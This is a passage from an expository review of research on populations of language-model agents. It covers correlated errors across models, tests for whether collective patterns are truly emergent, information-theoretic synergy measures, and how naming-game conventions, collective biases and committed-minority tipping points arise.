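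Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. Some wrong options would tempt almost anyone, so some agreement above one third is to be expected. But models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A builder who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

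*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models can outvote a better one even without shared errors, but unrelated errors would have scattered over the wrong options, and the correct answer would have won more often.

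Correlated errors in forecasts are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one forecaster tends to surprise the others. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though caution would be their only shared flaw.

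Shared judgement also matters outside voting. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in that model's ranking. If 20 firms' rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75<sup>20</sup>) would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, which was the same at every firm, but an applicant whom the models wrongly ranked low had little chance of an interview elsewhere.

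### Old theory, new theory or better experiments

In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that "agentic AI" is a new name for ideas that researchers had worked out by the 1990s, and that builders should adopt the existing work on negotiation, reputation and virtual organisations. La Malfa and colleagues agree that the field is revisiting solved problems. They add that language models learn to answer users rather than to deal with other agents, and they want training to include cooperation and competition. They also report the objection that a central program directing the agents is enough to coordinate complex work. That may be true of a closed team, but nobody can direct every agent in an open population.

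The older theory is most useful where its results depend only on outward behaviour. Sandholm's dispatch centres lost money on binding bids when their routes changed before they got an answer, which could happen to any bidder. The theory is less reliable where it assumes that agents calculate well. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents bargained over contracts written in anything from ordinary language to code, and did poorly when the parties' situations were unequal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which would give models the rules of a classical auction or bargaining procedure in plain language and check whether they follow them or fall back on habits such as splitting everything evenly. It would also test whether software that checks and repairs messages before delivery can recover some of the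 lost value.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that language models need new theory. They borrow from a long debate in psychology over whether traits or situations explain people's behaviour, in which interactionists hold that the two work together. A language model's traits come from training and include much knowledge about social life. Its situation is the prompt and the conversation so far, to which it adapts without changing its weights. Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning, by contrast, typically start with no social knowledge and change their weights as they interact.

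This is a good argument against treating language models like reinforcement learners. It is weaker against the older work on organisations and institutions, which often avoided assumptions about what agents know. We can also predict little from the claim that conduct depends on both training and situation until someone measures how much each contributes. Ferrarotti and colleagues propose benchmarks for this purpose. One could place the same model in different groups, and different models in the same group, and compare the results. This is easier with language models than with people, because researchers can replay an interaction and change a single prompt.

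Ferrarotti and colleagues also consider the objection that models with similar training will all behave alike. They reply that even identical models can produce different collective outcomes, depending on their starting conditions and history. Such models can still share errors, since differences between runs don't make the votes within a run independent. A hundred copies might settle on the left in one run and the right in another, and still all give the same wrong answer to a legal question.

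Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, are more concerned with method. They complain that builders improve multiagent systems by blind trial and error and cannot tell whether a better score comes from collaboration or from more computing. They propose a measure called collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ<sub>M</sub> ÷ Φ<sub>S</sub>

Γ is the ratio of Φ<sub>M</sub>, the group's performance, to Φ<sub>S</sub>, the best that a single agent can do with the same budget. Suppose a team of five scores 84%, which is 1.2 times the 70% scored by one agent that answers once. If that agent made five independent attempts and took the majority answer, it would also score 84%, so Γ would be 1 and the discussion within the team would have added nothing.

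This test is sensible for a team with a common goal, although a poorly chosen single-agent method will inflate Γ. It is harder to apply to a society because buyers and sellers with opposed interests, for example, have no common score to put in the numerator. Researchers must first decide whose outcomes count.

The three positions conflict less than they appear to. Classical theory is a good guide to what designers can place outside the agents, such as ledgers, message formats and gates. Researchers have to measure what the models themselves bring, using fair comparisons. Wang and colleagues similarly see language-model systems as an extension of classical systems, and consider the classical ones still essential for reliable low-level control and theoretical guarantees.

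| Classical concept | Present counterpart | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal message | Free text, often in a standard wrapper | No need for a common vocabulary | A single meaning that software can check |
| Stored belief | Training, prompt and retrieved memory | Breadth of knowledge | Lasting updates that a programmer can inspect |
| Explicit goal | Instruction in the prompt | Goals in ordinary language | A fixed rule for weighing one aim against another |
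| Commitment | Promise in a conversation, or an entry in a ledger | Terms that agents can draft themselves | Persistence, unless a ledger supplies it |
| Role | Persona description | Guidance in unforeseen situations | Exact limits of authority |
| Norm as a formula | Instructions and training | Coverage of cases nobody foresaw | A definite test for violations |
| Sanction on an agent | Sanction on its owner | A party that outlasts the task | Direct effect on whatever made the decision |
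| Contract net | The same steps, with bids written by a model | A wider range of tasks | Bids calculated from known costs |
| Shared object with locks | Announcements in conversation | Flexibility | Guaranteed protection against clashes |
| Independently designed agents | Many copies of a few models | Easier agreement on arbitrary choices | Independent errors and votes |

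## How can one tell that a collective pattern is emergent?

Suppose a hundred agents running on the same language model all end up driving on the left. They may have adjusted to one another until they all settled on one side, or each may have chosen left independently because the model is biased towards the word "left". The pattern is emergent only in the first case, where it arises from interaction. One cannot tell which happened from the final state alone.

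### Five rival explanations

A collective pattern may appear because the prompt asked for it, in which case it is not emergent. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), updated in September 2026, audits 576 simulations of social behaviour and finds that 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. In one study of fake news, the prompt told agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias", so their stubbornness shows only that they followed instructions.

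The model may also have learned the expected outcome from its training data, which includes accounts of many classic experiments. When the auditors showed six recent models the instructions from the studies, the models identified the experiment 65.2% of the time. Older models did so 50.8% of the time in a pilot on 39 papers. The problem may therefore be growing, though the two sets of studies differ.

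Agents may share a preference, as in the driving example. People may steer them, as the owners of some Moltbook accounts do.

Finally, the platform may produce the pattern, for instance by ranking some posts above others. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that posts following the site's own suggestions to agents received 4.9 times more engagement than other posts. In an experiment, the software that runs the game can also produce the pattern.

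No single test excludes all five.

| Test | What it can exclude | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Run one agent alone | A shared preference | Steering by people or the platform |
| Start groups from different positions | A shared preference or a known answer | A prompt that tells agents to compromise |
| Cut the agents off from one another | Anything that works without contact | A prompt that tells agents to coordinate |
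| Vary the group size | A fixed individual preference | Platform rules that depend on size |
| Change a few agents and trace the effect | A script that agents follow regardless of others | Trained habits of responding to others |
| Rename the options | A preference for a particular word | Recognition of the game's structure |
| Remove instructions one at a time | A prompt that asked for the pattern | Knowledge from training |
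| Check the timing of posts | Some steering by people | Human instructions that agents carry out on schedule |
| Show posts in random order | The platform's ranking | Its other rules and suggestions |

### Comparing the group with one agent

If an agent on its own chooses Left 90% of the time, about 90 of 100 independent agents will choose Left, and individual preference is enough to explain that result. The chance that all 100 choose Left is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000, so full agreement in run after run would be good evidence that something besides individual preference is causing it.

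Varying the group size provides a similar check. If agents with this preference acted independently, about 9 would be on the left in a group of ten, and about 900 in a group of 1,000. If agreement breaks down above a certain size, as in some experiments on conventions, a fixed preference cannot be the whole explanation. This inference requires that nothing else changes with group size, such as prompt length.

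Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, varied the opinions that groups of agents held before a discussion, on a scale from 0 to 100. If agents only average one another's views, a group that starts ten points higher should finish ten points higher, whereas all groups should finish at the same opinion if the model's own view decides the outcome.

On debatable claims, such as those about remote work, the groups settled on the average of their starting opinions. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished about 46 points below their starting average, while groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash still settled on theirs. Opinions near zero have little room to fall, which might distort these results, so Yang also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale. Water covers about 71% of the Earth's surface, and groups of Qwen3.7 Max converged on the same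 figure whether they started at 15 or at 90. Those agents reached a consensus, but the model's prior knowledge determined its value.

### Cutting the connection

A more direct test is to remove contact between the agents and change nothing else. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a store for its notes. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. In one run, one agent had a number whose digits add up to 34, the other had one whose digits add up to 39, and both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326. The prompts never mentioned other agents or said that the store was shared.

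Each agent wrote its half in the shared store, looked again and found the other's half. Both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. When each agent had a private store that looked the same, none of the 50 runs succeeded in either the original experiment or the rebuilt one. Training cannot explain the successes, because no model could have known the other agent's random number from training.

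The prompt mattered in a less obvious way, through the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents running on GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs with this instruction but in only one without it, because they otherwise did not look again after their partner had written its half. The instruction was not a request for coordination, so a researcher who checked only for explicit requests to cooperate would have missed its effect.

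When researchers have only records of past behaviour, they can shuffle the records. Suppose agent A's guesses seem to rise whenever agent B's fall. Pairing A's guess in round 5 with B's in round 12, and so on, should destroy any link between them. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how strong a link chance alone would produce.

But shuffling also destroys links that come from a shared signal. Two strangers who carry umbrellas on the same days appear coordinated, and shuffling the days would remove the pattern, even though they were only responding to the weather. Comparing the real records with shuffled ones therefore can't rule out that the pattern arose because a platform sent every agent the same news.

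Moltbook agents typically wake on a regular schedule, so Li treated irregular gaps between an agent's posts as a sign that a person had intervened. The test can miss some interventions, because an owner can also tell an agent what to post at its next scheduled time.

### Does it matter if the model recognises the game?

In an experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, agents met in random pairs, and both earned points if they chose the same option from a short list. Whole populations came to agree on one option. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. They showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and many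 predicted that the players would converge.

The original experiment also used nonsense strings as options. Barrie and Törnberg argue that such renaming doesn't help, because the payoffs still reveal the kind of game. They also point out that the software reduced an agent's list to the matching option after each success, which makes later matches more likely.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models misunderstood their situation. When asked directly, every model they tested responded that it faced one opponent, although it was meeting members of a population. Repeating the first successful choice forever would be sensible against one opponent, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different options.

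They also found that agents that showed no preference when tested alone formed populations that favoured some options over others. Small groups of agents that always chose a rival option could overturn an established convention, which should not happen if the others were following a fixed script.

The reply is convincing about which option wins, since the payoffs are the same for all of them and the rules of the game favour none, but less convincing about why the agents agree at all, because a model may well have learned from its training to adapt to its partners. A simulation meant to show how humans form conventions is weak evidence if the model is only reproducing the literature. This matters less for predicting what deployed agents will do, because those agents will have been trained on the same literature.

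### Changing one agent

Yang also measured influence directly by changing one neighbour's stated opinion and recording how far an agent's answer moved. For each ten points of change, Claude Opus 4.8's answer moved 1.5 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's moved 4.3. Both models' answers moved about as far when the number was not attributed to a neighbour, so the influence depended little on the number coming from one.

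These one-to-one tests were misleading about how groups would behave. DeepSeek's agents responded most to a single neighbour, yet groups of six remained divided after discussing in free text. Claude and GPT-5.5 responded least, and their groups converged. Yang could predict convergence much better by measuring how an agent responded to a whole group.

### Information that agents carry only together

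Another approach is to check whether agents together predict the group's outcome better than any one of them does alone. This approach measures information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is 1 only when their choices differ.

| A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
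| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. If we learn that A chose 0, the outcome is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A's choice alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the outcome, and so does B's. The two choices together determine the outcome, so they give 1 bit. Information that is available only from the parts together is called synergy.

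Now suppose that A and B always make the same choice and the outcome equals that choice. Each carries 1 bit, but learning the second choice adds nothing to the first. This is redundancy. In general, the information that two agents carry about an outcome divides into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. One difficulty is that researchers don't agree on how to calculate the four parts of this decomposition. If the outcome is 1 only when both agents choose 1, each choice carries 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, and the two together carry 0.81. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two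 individual amounts, which leaves 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas use a stricter measure for the same case and get 0.31 bits of synergy.

A deeper difficulty is that synergy can arise without coordination. In the first example, A and B chose at random and never interacted, so the one bit of synergy came entirely from the rule that turned their choices into an outcome. To detect coordination, researchers have to check whether the agents' present behaviour predicts the group's future, and compare the result with what uncoordinated agents would produce.

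### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) did this with groups of ten agents. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size or the others' guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

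The game is hard for identical agents. If the target is 203 and all ten agents guess 20, the total is 200. If they all then guess 21, it is 210. The group succeeds only if its members don't all guess the same number, for example if seven guess 20 and three guess 21.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

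One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

*S* = *I*(*V*<sub>t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>k,t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>)

*V*<sub>t</sub> is the group's error in round *t*, *X*<sub>k,t</sub> is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and *I* is the information that one quantity carries about another. A positive *S* suggests synergy. A negative *S* is inconclusive, because when several agents share information, the formula subtracts it once for each of them. A second measure is used to test for synergy between pairs of agents.

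Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any lasting roles, while rearranging the rounds disrupts how agents adjust to one another over time.

Both measures indicated synergy across the experiment as a whole, but the evidence from individual groups was weaker. On the first measure, only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence from this measure depends on pooling many groups. On the pairwise measure, about 32% passed.

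Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, regardless of which personas they had. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only with the third prompt. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so this is good evidence that a prompt can steer coordination. But the third prompt told agents to complement one another, so the result isn't evidence that such coordination arises without being requested.

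All the agents also received the same feedback, which could make their guesses correlate even if they ignored one another. Riedl therefore subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that follow the feedback and ignore one another. In a version of the test that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only groups with the third prompt still showed pairwise synergy. The same groups failed an easier version that removed only steady trends over time. Riedl attributes this failure to sparse data, but the result still depends on the method.

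Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per condition. The three more capable ones again showed signs of synergy. Llama 3.1 8B mostly swung between guessing too high and too low, and at most 14% of its groups succeeded in any condition. Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning about what the others might do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it.

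### What a synergy score leaves open

Small samples make synergy look larger than it is. If two unrelated coins are tossed twice each and both happen to show one head and one tail, either coin appears to predict the other perfectly. Groups that solve the guessing game quickly leave few rounds to analyse, so Riedl had to correct for this bias. Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting the correction, the type of shuffling and at least one alternative measure.

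A synergy score can also miss emergent behaviour. If a hundred agents with no initial preference all settle on the left in some runs and all on the right in others, any one agent's final choice is enough to predict the rest. The information in their choices is then entirely redundant, even though the convention arose from interaction. Synergy is therefore better evidence of complementary roles than of emergence in general.

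Synergy also does not show that the coordination is useful. In Riedl's main experiment, success did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Groups with more of both synergy and redundancy did better, though neither predicted success on its own. This fits the idea that members need a common aim as well as different contributions.

In Riedl's game, a group probably couldn't beat a single agent, and Riedl did not set out to show that it could. The target lies between 0 and 500, so one agent free to guess any number in that range could find it in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with the plain prompt succeeded 60% of the time. On Fan and colleagues' measure of collaboration gain, these groups would score 0.6 against such an agent, however much synergy they showed.

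## How do shared conventions arise when nobody lays them down?

When nobody announces a convention, agents with no initial preference have to reach one by adjusting to the few others they meet. Before language models existed, researchers had worked out several ways this can happen, and a simple game from that period is now a standard test for populations of language models.

### Norms need punishment, conventions don't

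In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 players who could cheat one another. A player's boldness was the risk of being seen that it would accept, and its vengefulness was how often it punished cheating it saw. Cheating earned a player 3 points and took 1 from each of the others. Each punishment took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. High scorers had more offspring, which inherited their boldness and vengefulness apart from occasional mutations.

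Even mild vengefulness deters cheating in this game. If each of the other 19 players has a 50% chance of seeing the cheating and punishes one time in ten, the cheat gains 3 points but can expect to lose 19 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 9 ≈ 8.6. But punishers lose points by punishing, while everyone shares the benefit, so they leave fewer offspring than players who don't punish. Vengefulness therefore tended to decline, and cheating spread. Axelrod made the norm hold by having players also punish anyone who saw cheating and did nothing. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo reported in 2005 that the norm could collapse when they ran the same model for longer.

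A convention needs no such enforcement, but the difficulty is getting everyone to adopt the same one, such as driving on the same side of the road. Adam Walker and Michael Wooldridge (1995), in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested sixteen mechanisms that agents could use to do this with only local information. Under the simplest kind of rule, an agent switches when most of the agents it has met behave differently from it. Under others, agents also pass on what they remember, for example after doing well.

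### A few rounds of the naming game

The naming game, which grew out of work by Luc Steels in the 1990s, models how a population comes to use one word for a thing. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classic rules. Each round pairs a random speaker with a random listener. The speaker says one of the words it knows, or invents one if it knows none. If the listener knows the word, the round succeeds and both agents forget all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list.

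Here is one possible game with four agents:

| Round | What happens | A knows | B knows | C knows | D knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "bako" and says it to B | bako | bako | – | – |
| 2 | C invents "tiru" and says it to D | bako | bako | tiru | tiru |
| 3 | B says "bako" to C | bako | bako | tiru, bako | tiru |
| 4 | D says "tiru" to A | bako, tiru | bako | tiru, bako | tiru |
| 5 | A says "bako" to C, who knows it | bako | bako | bako | tiru |
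| 6 | B says "bako" to D | bako | bako | bako | tiru, bako |
| 7 | C says "bako" to D, who knows it | bako | bako | bako | bako |

In round 5, A knew both words and could just as well have said "tiru". A, C and D would then have known only "tiru", and it would probably have become the group's word. Each agent only kept the word that had just worked with one partner, without trying to give the group a common word.

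Large populations first accumulate many words, then the agents' lists slowly come to overlap, and finally the population settles on one word quite suddenly. The number of rounds this takes grows as *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, where *N* is the number of agents. A population 100 times larger therefore needs 1,000 times as many rounds, or ten times as many per agent.

In the version that researchers use with people and with most language models, two agents choose a word at the same time and then see each other's choice. Each might gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch. As in the driving game, an agent does best by choosing what its partner is most likely to choose, which it can judge only from its own recent meetings. Each match gives both agents a reason to use the word again with others, although no agent earns points for agreement across the population.

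### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran this version with groups of 24 agents, using the payoffs above. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents chose from ten letters, listed in a new random order each time. Each agent's prompt gave the rules and the agent's last five meetings, but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population.

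Every model's populations agreed on a single letter. All but those running on Llama 2, the oldest model, did so within 15 population rounds. If a population round is *N* meetings, as in the group's later work, that is 360 meetings, or about 30 per agent. Populations of 200 also agreed, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters. With the whole alphabet, groups of Llama 3 agents always settled on A because each agent already favoured it.

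Agents that favour the same option from the start can appear to have negotiated a convention. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) reports running a similar game on twelve smaller models, ten of which formed conventions. Six did so after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Transcripts for five of these six showed that the agents had matched from the first meeting, always on the first name in the list, which they had all seen in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models still converged on a common name, but took 75 to 129 meetings. They therefore shared a preference for certain names, but also had to adjust their choices somewhat.

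Not every model reaches agreement easily. De Nobili and colleagues kept the classic rules but had a language model decide whether the listener accepted a word. With randomness at its lowest setting, a population of 150 Phi-3 agents had not agreed after 175,000 meetings, because the model kept rejecting words that were already on the listener's list. The population agreed sooner with more randomness. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible, because the question began "Do we add", and "no" is a sensible answer if the word is already on the list.

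### A bias that no first choice reveals

Ashery and colleagues then cut the options to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each about half the time, so one would expect each letter to win about half the runs. The supplement to the preprint, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), gives the raw counts:

| Model | First choices of M | Runs won by M | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
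|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

This is collective bias, a population's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than its members' own preferences explain. The evidence is very strong for the three Llama models. It is weak for Claude, because 40 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

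The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeats its letter, and after one mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. Neither habit favours M, but an asymmetry appears after two mismatches. An agent that said M when its partner said Q, then Q when its partner said M, goes back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it goes back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the third choice is M 56% of the time. Other agents then encounter M more often, which makes them more likely to say it too.

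"No individual bias" therefore means only that agents have no preference on their first move. The uneven response to mismatches is a property of the individual model, and a tester could find it in a single copy by giving it invented histories. But the histories that matter are the ones a population tends to produce, and identifying them requires some account of how the agents interact.

### Committed minorities

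The last two columns of the table come from a test of how firmly a population holds a convention. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful meetings on one letter. They then added committed agents, which always said the other letter. If there were enough committed agents, the rest of the population switched; otherwise the two letters coexisted.

Experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25%. It varied far more among the models, and replacing the letter that tended to win in the first place usually took a larger committed group. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations gave up M only when two thirds of the agents were committed to Q. The figures are not strictly comparable between models, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five and played only three runs. Bin Tareaf also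 found tipping points on either side of the human figure. Of the seven models with a measurable tipping point, two tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more.

The points in these games exist only in the prompt, and an agent doesn't have to spend anything to change letters. A firm whose software uses an established data format would have to pay to switch formats, so it would probably resist the change for longer.

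### Simulating thousands of agents

Running a language model for every choice is too slow for very large populations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoid this by recording in advance what the model would do in every situation. When there are two words to choose from, a meeting has four possible outcomes, because the agent and its partner each say one of the two. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories.

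Flint and colleagues put each memory into a prompt and read the scores that the model gives the two words just before it answers. A standard formula turns the scores *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> into a probability:

P(word 1) = e<sup>*w*₁/T</sup> ÷ (e<sup>*w*₁/T</sup> + e<sup>*w*₂/T</sup>)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.5 and T is 0.5, the model picks the first word 73% of the time. The table of 1,365 probabilities is the model's policy for this game. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with the listed probability. Flint and colleagues compared these simulations with smaller populations of real language models, and the results matched closely.

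The method depends on having few options. With ten words, a meeting has 100 possible outcomes, so five meetings could produce 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion, different memories.

Flint and colleagues used eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", and policies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. They found that interaction can change an individual preference in three ways:

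- **It can amplify the preference.** Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on "Mexican" more often than the individual preference would suggest.
- **It can create one.** GPT agents began neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of 24 settled on "African" more often.
- **It can reverse one.** Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations settled on "gay".

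In the classic naming game, populations of agents with a built-in preference only amplify that preference. In language-model populations, the effect depends on the model as well as the words. Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but "her" won in groups of Qwen or Phi agents and "his" won in groups of GPT or Llama agents.

Flint and colleagues stress that the bias is internal to the game. It is a gap between what agents choose alone and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values, so these results don't show that a population has adopted bad values. The words describe nobody and lead to no decision about anyone, so a population that converges on "his" has not treated men better than women.

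### Why large populations become predictable

With three GPT agents, "African" won 60% of the runs that reached agreement. It won 72% with ten agents, 98% with 100 and essentially all with 1,000. For every model and pair of words, one word won more reliably as the population grew, until the outcome was certain. For Llama with "short" and "tall", two agents were enough for certainty, but for Qwen with "Black" and "White", chance still played a part until there were about 10,000.

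A simplified example shows how size can have this effect. Suppose agents change their word only after a mismatch. An agent that said Q then switches to M 97% of the time, while one that said M switches to Q 92% of the time. On average, each mismatch adds 0.05 agents to the M side. If the population is evenly split, about half of all meetings are mismatches:

| Agents and meetings | Mismatches | Average gain for M | Typical effect of luck |
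|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.25 agents | 0.7 agents |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 250 agents | 23 agents |

In the small population, luck easily outweighs the pull towards M, so either word can become the convention. In the large one, the pull is about eleven times stronger than luck. The pull grows in proportion to the number of agents, but luck grows only with the square root of that number.

Flint and colleagues make the full argument with a mean-field theory, which treats the population as so large that luck averages out completely. Let *x*<sub>k</sub> be the share of agents with memory *k*. It changes over time as

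d*x*<sub>k</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts agents that stop having memory *k* because they have a new meeting to remember. The second counts agents that start having it. An agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* in a fraction *x*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub> of meetings, and *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the chance that it has memory *k* afterwards. The equation has no random part and every population starts with empty memories, so every very large population follows the same path to the same result.

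Full agreement on either word is an equilibrium of this equation, but it may be unstable. If agreement on the losing word is unstable, the slightest disturbance drives the population away from it. In other cases both agreements are stable, with a threshold between them. The population starts on the winning word's side of the threshold, and only a small population crosses it by chance. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, so large populations never settle on either word.

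The reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more, so anyone who tested five agents would have predicted the wrong word for fifty. The same reasoning can explain this. In a tiny group, the first few choices often decide the word, and they reflect what agents prefer before they have any memories. A larger group takes longer to settle, so the agents' responses to mixed experiences have time to outweigh that preference.

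A word that always wins may still be a convention if agreement on the other word would also be stable. A population that somehow started on the losing word would then keep to it, so agents still use the winning word because the others do. If agreement on the losing word is unstable, it is much harder to argue that the winning word is a convention. *In Search of Machine Normativity* raises a similar doubt about norms: a norm could have turned out otherwise, so whether a population's shared habit counts as one may depend on the population's size.

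### Realistic networks

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other, but real agents usually deal with a limited set of partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents three fixed neighbours and ten letters to choose from. Most neighbours learned to choose the same letter, but the group often kept several letters in use. Agents that linked different clusters did worst, because their neighbours favoured different letters.

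More memory made agreement harder. In networks without tight clusters, agents that remembered two meetings matched in 99.6% of their final meetings, while those that remembered ten matched in 85%. Agents with long memories still remember old failures and letters that others have already dropped. In clustered networks, agents with long memories settled quickly, after about 190 meetings, but different clusters typically settled on different letters.

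Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on larger networks. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The exceptions were two GPT pairs. "She" beat "he" in every run with 10,000 agents when any two could meet, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had only four neighbours. Agreement also took up to twelve times as long on sparse networks. However, Llama populations on these networks could agree on "young" or "old", which they never did at these sizes when any two agents could meet.

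The position of committed agents mattered more. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, a median of 16% of agents had to be committed to overturn a convention if they were placed at random. If they occupied the hubs, 3% were enough, and if they occupied the least connected positions, it took 35%.

These three figures are closer when converted to shares of all the places in meetings. An agent in this network has 8.6 neighbours on average, but the best-connected 2.5% have about 55 each, so they fill about 16% of the places. The least connected 35% have about four each and also fill about 16%. The medians cover many word pairs and four models, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that a minority's power depends less on its headcount than on its share of the conversations. Someone who wanted to change a population's convention would need far fewer agents if they could place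 them at the network's hubs.

### Populations that mix models

Each population in these experiments ran on a single model. An open marketplace would have agents from several companies, and Flint and colleagues suggest studying mixed populations next. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert made a limited start by showing Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini 240 histories from their Gemini groups. Claude chose the same letter as Gemini 95% of the time, and GPT-4o mini did so 94% of the time.

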